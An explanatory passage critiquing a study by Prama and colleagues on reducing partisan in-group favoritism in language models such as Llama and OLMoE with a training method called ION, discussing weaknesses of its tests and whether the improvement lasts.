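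The treated models may also have written about different topics. Words found only in their "we" sentences included "family-owned", "services" and "announce", which suggests that "we" often referred to a business. Business announcements are rarely hostile, so the scores could fall without the models becoming fairer when they do write about rival groups.

Political personas still raised the scores after ION. With either persona, Llama's hostility score was about 35, down from about 95 before treatment but still nearly twice its score without a persona. The improvement is large, but this is a weak test of whether personas can bring favoritism back, because the training data included sentences from the same two personas. Football fans, rival companies or invented teams would be better tests. So would a task in which the model divides points or chooses job applicants, since the training only changed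 how models wrote about groups.

Prama and colleagues didn't report training the treated models further, so it is unknown how long the improvement would last. They later found that GPT-2 Small kept nearly all of its top "we" and "they" edges after ION, which is a reason to test this but doesn't show whether the favoritism would return. A direct test would train Llama on the same partisan tweets with and without ION beforehand. If the treated model's favoritism matched the untreated model's after a few hundred tweets, that would suggest ION had mostly hidden the tendency rather than removed it.

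OLMoE, an open model, could serve as a rough substitute for a clean model. Prama and colleagues attribute its low scores to the lack of social media in its base training. Its hostility score was 22 with a conservative persona and 20 with a liberal one, lower than Llama's after ION. OLMoE has a different design from Llama and may learn at a different speed, so researchers would also have to compare how quickly the two models learn an unrelated habit.
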